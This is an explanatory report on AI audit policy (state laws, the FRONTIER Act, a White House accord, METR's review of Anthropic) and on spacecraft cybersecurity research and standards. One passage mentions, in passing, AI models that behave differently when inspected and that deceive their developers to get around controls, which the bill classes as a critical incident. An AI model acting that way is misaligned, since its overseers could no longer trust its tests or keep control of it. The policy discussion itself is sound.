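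The plan also addresses two weaknesses of the 2021 proposal. Audit findings would expire when the conditions behind them changed, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The plan is less definite about how auditors would be paid, but Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company.

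### State laws, a federal bill and a White House accord

Three US states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of the measures. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to be audited. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and its companion, AB 1405, bans anyone outside a state registry from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors.

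The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create a national system with two kinds of check. In September, OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The simpler check is a yearly audit of whether a "large" developer has followed its own published safety framework. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Under the U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules prevent an open bribe, but an auditor who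 wants to be hired again must still keep the client happy, which is the incentive that distorted the Gujarat audits.

"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. Unlike the yearly auditor, an IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

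An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The government could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one. Both provisions give IVOs a reason to be strict, although a similar threat did not deter Arthur Andersen.

The IVO's standard is much vaguer than an IAAIS rule. A company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of each, but nobody has the data to settle a disagreement about the probability of a disaster. Suppose two IVOs agree that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and that the model's benefits are worth $5 billion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 1% would calculate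 an expected loss of $10 billion and fail it.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. If it became law, it would also block states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in this area. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the statutes this clause targets, so the bill could replace the one audit requirement states have enacted.

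The White House has taken a voluntary route. Mascellino (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

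Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

| Measure | Who audits | What they audit | Who sees the result | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Frontier developers, every year | The public, under the law's publication rules | Yes |
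| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state registry | Whatever a client commissions | No required audience | On auditors, who must register |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Legislators receive the study | Only on the commission |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | A third party that the developer hires | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Officials; the public sees a redacted copy | Only if enacted; fines of up to $1 million a day per violation |
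| FRONTIER Act, verification | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | Whether the framework and practices are adequate | Officials and the developer; the public sees a redacted copy | Only if enacted; same fines |
| White House accord | An external auditor that the company hires | "Model safety" | Publication is not among the agreed milestones | No |

### METR's review of Anthropic

A November 2026 review shows how hard it is to give an auditor access to internal data and also inform the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied such data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with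 research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

The access was clearly useful, since METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which would have been hard for an outsider to establish without internal data. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible too, because publishing a faster way to develop AI could increase the risks the review was meant to measure. But readers cannot check METR's estimate, and the company under review decided what they could see. Readers have to rely on METR's reputation, much as investors once relied on Arthur Andersen's.

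The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by letting officials request an IVO's full report and challenge redactions that seemed too broad. The bill is inconsistent about the yearly audit. One clause entitles the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send that official an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to resolve this, because an official who sees only the redacted report would know little more than the public.

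### Comparison with the 2021 design

By the end of 2026, governments were doing most of the enforcing, rather than insurers or courts. Insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude some AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to demand audits of those risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on these requests quickly. The FRONTIER Act would limit the role of courts. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade more organisations to become IVOs, but it would remove the auditor liability that the 2021 paper found lacking.

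Risk assessment has survived best of the AAA principles. The bill would require a developer to publish its assessment of catastrophic risks no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. The government would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This is the closest any of these measures comes to a building code, though the requirements would apply to the company's procedures rather than to the model.

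The audit trail has fared worse. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and very large ones would keep audit reports and supporting material for at least five years, but nothing like a flight recorder would log a model's actions. Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. Logging a chatbot's actions would also record its users' private conversations, a problem that a car's recorder largely avoids.

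In the 2021 paper, adherence meant following rules that came from outside the company, but under the bill, auditors check each year only whether a company has "substantially complied" with a framework it wrote itself. A cautious company that promises a great deal could therefore fail an audit that a company promising the minimum would pass.

These differences partly reflect what is being audited. A car or a medical device has an intended use, so an auditor can list the conditions it should handle and test it in them. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will build with it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can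 do damage before release, while staff use it internally or if someone steals it.

Unlike a car's sensor, an AI model may also behave differently when an inspector is present. The FRONTIER Act lists a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls as a critical safety incident, so an auditor cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards. A crash usually leaves a wreck and a known vehicle for investigators to examine, but if a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and the developer's auditor may have no incident to investigate.

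## Falco's work on spacecraft security and cyber risk

Falco's attack planner for cities began with funding from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which wanted a program that could list the threats to its space missions. Spacecraft later became the main subject of his research. Like the self-driving car in the 2021 paper, a spacecraft operates autonomously, but nobody can bring it in for repair when something goes wrong.

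### Why spacecraft are hard to secure

Thummala, Rice and Falco argue in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* (2026) that a combination of constraints makes spacecraft hard to protect. Engineers on the ground face each one too, but seldom all of them at once.

A spacecraft's hardware can almost never be replaced after launch. A navigation satellite may work for 15 years with the security chips it carried into orbit. Its operator can change the encryption keys and some of the software, but cannot replace the chips if codebreakers defeat the methods they use.

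Operators also have little time to communicate with a satellite in low orbit. The satellite is in view of a ground station only while the angle between them, measured from the Earth's centre, is less than ψ, where cos ψ = R/(R + h), R is the Earth's radius and h is the satellite's altitude. At an altitude of 500 km, ψ is about 22 degrees. The satellite is therefore in view for at most 44 of the 360 degrees of its orbit, or between 11 and 12 minutes of each 94-minute orbit.

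A software update can take weeks under these conditions. Thummala and colleagues give the example of a CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard ten-centimetre units) that receives 9,600 bits per second for ten minutes a day. At 720,000 bytes a day, a 30-megabyte update would take about six weeks even if the link carried nothing else. If the update fails, the satellite may never start again. Careful operators keep a second copy of the software on board, but this uses scarce memory, and some cheap satellites do without it.

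A satellite's onboard computer has little power to spare for security because it must keep the craft stable and run each task on time. Radiation also causes random faults, and if it flips one bit of a stored encryption key, the satellite may reject genuine commands. Processors that resist radiation and have formal security certification can cost 100 times as much as commercial ones, so firms with small budgets buy ordinary parts, often with weaker guarantees about who made them. Designs also vary so much that a security set-up for one satellite may not suit the next, whereas water and power companies often use the same controllers at many sites.

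Some damage is permanent. If an intruder points the solar panels away from the Sun, the battery runs down, the heaters and radio stop, and the cold may ruin the electronics. Even a tiny, unauthorised push can matter. A change in speed of one millimetre per second along the orbit moves a satellite more than three kilometres from its expected position in two weeks, and correcting it uses fuel that nobody can replace. (The equation that Thummala and colleagues print for this drift would limit it to a few metres, because it omits the term that grows with time. The standard equations of orbital motion do support their conclusion.)

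A spacecraft's isolation also helps its defenders. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that the command link is usually the only digital way in, and that engineers already design spacecraft to survive unexpected faults. In the February 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, the intruders used the ground network's own management commands to wipe the memory of tens of thousands of customers' terminals. They did not attack the satellite itself, so even a perfectly secure satellite would not have prevented the damage.

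### The 2018 recommendations and Space Policy Directive 5

Falco published two sets of recommendations on space security in 2018. "Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems", in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*, was aimed at reducing the risks of the growing commercial space industry. *Job One for Space Force*, a Belfer Center policy paper that he wrote at Harvard, was addressed to satellite organisations and the government. President Trump had just endorsed creating a Space Force, and Falco argued that protecting satellites from hackers should be one of its first missions, as his colleague Sulmeyer (2018) explained in *The Space Force Should Improve the Cybersecurity of Space Assets*.

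In September 2020 Trump issued Space Policy Directive 5, *Cybersecurity Principles for Space Systems*, which has the same title as Falco's journal article. Falco, Henry and colleagues write in *An International Technical Standard for Commercial Space System Cybersecurity* (2022) that the directive draws on the article. The directive cites no research, and Falco has a stake in the claim. Comparing the directive with "Job One" gives a better idea of which proposals the government was willing to adopt.

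| Subject | "Job One" (2018) | Directive 5 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing security standards | Apply them, and write new ones for parts unique to space | Apply ordinary security principles, and build in remote updates before launch |
| Encryption | Encrypt satellite communications, even for data that will become public | Consider authentication or encryption, depending on the risk |
| Sharing information on threats | Create a centre that agencies relying on satellites must join | Share through such centres as far as possible |
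| Reporting attacks | Make it compulsory where satellites support critical infrastructure | Operators "should" share information on incidents |
| Enforcement | Put security conditions in government contracts | Agencies work with industry to promote good practice |

The two documents agree on much of the technical advice, but most of it was already common in the security profession, so the overlap is weak evidence that "Job One" influenced the directive. The directive contains none of the compulsory measures in "Job One". It also doesn't name an official to oversee the policy or require agencies to report on their progress, as Fidler noted in *The White House Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Activities in Outer Space*. The industry had already set up an information-sharing centre, the Space ISAC, in 2019.

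### Spacecraft that make their own decisions

A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time out of contact, so its software has to deal with an attack before anyone on the ground knows about it. Thummala and colleagues estimate the delay for an attack that begins just after contact ends. The satellite waits about one orbit to report the problem, engineers analyse it, and the satellite then waits about another orbit for instructions. With a 90-minute orbit and two hours of analysis, the delay is five hours. Although they call this a lower bound, an operator with several ground stations could respond sooner. With only one station, the wait would often be longer, because the Earth's rotation carries the station away from the satellite's path.

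The software may have to risk either obeying an intruder or refusing the satellite's owner. Suppose a command fails its security check when the satellite has five minutes to turn towards a target. If the sender is an intruder, the satellite should refuse. But if radiation has damaged the satellite's stored key, the command may be genuine, and a satellite that keeps refusing commands could lose contact with its owner for good. Designers can reduce this risk with error-correcting memory and regular checks of the keys, but they still have to decide before launch how much the satellite may do while it is unclear why the check failed.

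The satellite also acts on an estimate of its position, direction and speed, which it calculates from sensor readings. Someone who falsifies those readings can make correctly working software take the wrong action. Automatic fault protection can make the damage worse. For example, if a false reading shows a full battery, the satellite may stop charging when the battery is nearly empty.

In a 2023 conference paper, "WannaFly", Falco concluded that criminals could hold a spacecraft itself to ransom, as they have done with hospitals and city governments. The paper was the first public account of how such an attack might work. The owner would be in a worse position than a hospital, because nobody could inspect the craft after a payment to confirm that the intruder had gone. Defences therefore have to be in place at launch. For spacecraft in general, Thummala and colleagues recommend thorough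 security checks before launch and a reliable way to return to an earlier version of the software, both of which would help against a ransom attack.

Trust is harder to establish when several owners share a spacecraft. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave Falco a Young Faculty Award for ORBITS, a project on this problem. It concerns "hosted payloads", instruments that one organisation flies on another's satellite. The project proposes a "zero-trust" design, in which no component accepts a request merely because it comes from inside the system. For example, if a company's camera sent a request to turn the satellite, the satellite would first check the camera's identity and whether it was allowed to make that request.

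ORBITS would use a blockchain for transactions between the parties, as the vehicle black box did for software records. This could give owners who don't trust each other a shared record to consult after a dispute. But like the vehicle's record, it could contain false readings, because a component can prove its identity and still send one. Each satellite would also need enough memory and contact time to keep its copy of the record up to date.

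### The 2025 order on government contracts

The US government moved closer to compulsory rules in January 2025, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14144. Its space section, published in the Federal Register (2025), gave NASA and the agencies responsible for weather and land-survey satellites 180 days to recommend new security terms for civil space contracts. For the riskiest systems, the terms would have to cover four protections for commands:

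- encrypting them
- detecting any changes on the way
- confirming that an authorised person sent them
- rejecting all others

Manufacturers would also have to follow secure development practices and provide ways to detect and recover from suspicious activity.

Cornell says that Falco's work influenced the order and points to *Minimum Requirements for Space System Cybersecurity* (2024). That paper derives the smallest set of design principles that can together achieve one mission priority, preventing the permanent loss of control of a satellite. The order's emphasis on commands fits this priority well, but the similarity alone can't show that the government took the idea from Falco. Directive 5 had already recommended protecting command links, and NASA's standard required both encryption and authentication.

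In June 2025, President Trump removed several other parts of the order but kept the space section, which the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) renumbered from 3(e) to 3(c). The law firm Wiley confirmed in *President Trump’s Cyber Mandate* (2025) that the duty to update the contract requirements had survived. But the section places duties on officials, and the requirements would bind manufacturers only after the council that writes federal purchasing rules amended those rules. Even then, the requirements would apply only to new civil systems that the government buys, not to satellites that private companies build for private customers.

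The order also requires agencies to keep verifying the security of federal space systems through tests, exercises and simulations. This is more demanding than an annual audit, but it isn't independent if agencies test their own satellites.

### The IEEE design standard

In their 2022 paper, Falco, Henry and 39 co-authors complained that existing guidance was too general for engineers to build from. They called for an international technical standard for the ready-made modules that commercial satellite companies buy. The engineering association IEEE took up the work, with Falco chairing the working group. IEEE approved standard 3536 in March 2026 and published it in July (IEEE, 2026).

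According to IEEE's *P3536* page, designers following the standard first list the failures that would ruin the mission and use existing design documents to identify the parts of the system involved in each. They then work out how an attacker could reach those parts, choose protections, and check that each protection relates to one of the listed failures. The result is a set of technical requirements for the engineers who build the system.

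*Secure-by-component* (2024), which Falco co-wrote with Viswanathan, Bailey and colleagues, demonstrates an earlier version of the method on a star tracker, a camera that compares its images of the stars with a stored catalogue to work out which way a spacecraft is facing. The paper lists the tracker's inputs, its outputs and the other equipment it depends on, then identifies threats to each. An intruder could send the tracker false data, alter its catalogue or overload it with commands. The analysis produces 35 requirements, including that the tracker must use cryptography to detect changes to its star map and must use only communication protocols that allow authenticated encryption.

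A cheap CubeSat may be unable to meet all 35 requirements, so its designers would keep those that prevent the failures they consider most serious. This flexibility makes the method practical for small missions, but it also lets designers justify weak security. If they leave a failure off the list, the process produces no requirement to prevent it. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that secure components do not guarantee a secure spacecraft. Their example shows that engineers can derive detailed requirements this way, but to learn whether the requirements stop attacks, testers would have to try to break into systems built with and without them.

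IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, so checking compliance is up to whoever imposes the standard, such as a space agency that writes it into a contract and hires an outside assessor. An assessor could use the designers' list of failures to trace why they chose each protection. But the process does not set one minimum level of security for every spacecraft, so it only partly resembles the missing "building code" for automated systems. P3349, a companion project still in development, is intended to define specific security controls.

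The standard will do little for satellites already in orbit. Falco said the aim was to rule out whole classes of security problems in future satellites, according to *Secure-by-design space systems pushed amid increased cyber threats*, SC Magazine's summary of a CyberScoop report.

### Testimony on Chinese data collection

Falco is also concerned about suppliers of drones and other aircraft. In April 2026 he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China collects apparently harmless "pattern-of-life" data and combines it to learn about American technology. For example, the times and places of a drone's flights could reveal a test schedule even if the drone recorded nothing secret. In his research, Falco also looks for Chinese-made components that could leak data or let someone control a machine remotely. Such a capability makes a part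 risky, but investigators need further evidence to show that anyone has used it for spying.

### Planning to survive an attack

Falco applied similar ideas to ordinary organisations in *Confronting Cyber Risk* (2022), written with Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, and published by Oxford University Press. Falco and Rosenbach call their strategy "embedded endurance". "Embedded" refers to the way each computer system depends on others inside and outside the organisation, and "endurance" to the ability to keep working through an attack. The book divides cyber risk into operational, reputational and legal risk, and gives managers a ten-step process for applying the strategy.

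One reason to plan for surviving attacks is that it can reduce expected losses. Suppose a company has a 20% chance each year of an attack that would stop its work for ten days, at a cost of $5 million a day. Its expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million a year. Halving the chance of an attack through better prevention reduces this to $5 million. Shortening the stoppage to two days through better recovery plans reduces it to $2 million, and doing both reduces it to $1 million. The best mix depends on what each measure costs. Recovery plans can't make stolen data secret again, so a company that holds medical records has more reason to spend on prevention.

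The attack on Colonial Pipeline, one of the book's cases, shows why managers need to consider how their systems depend on one another. In May 2021 criminals entered the fuel company's network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They stole data and locked business computers. As a precaution, the company then shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days. The table applies the book's three kinds of risk to the attack, with examples of measures that might have helped.

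| Kind of risk | What happened | Prevention | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Fuel deliveries stopped for days | Close unused accounts and require a second proof of identity at login | Separate the pipeline controls from the office network and practise running them alone |
| Reputational | Drivers queued for fuel and the public learned of the ransom | The same login controls | Prepare honest public updates and arrange other fuel supplies |
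| Legal | Customers sued and a regulator proposed a fine | Check security and emergency plans against the rules | Keep records of decisions and know whom to notify |

The login controls would have been cheap and might have stopped this attack. But a company with thousands of accounts will probably leave one unprotected eventually, and Colonial lost the most from having to stop the pipeline when its office computers failed. Paying the ransom did little to speed up recovery, because the criminals' unlocking tool was so slow that the company relied on its own backups. US authorities later recovered most of the bitcoin Colonial had paid.

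Colonial's experience makes the strategy plausible but does not test it, since the measures in the table benefit from hindsight. The book relies on short case studies like this one. A proper test would follow similar companies that did and did not adopt the ten steps and compare how often attackers got in, how long each company took to recover and how much it lost.
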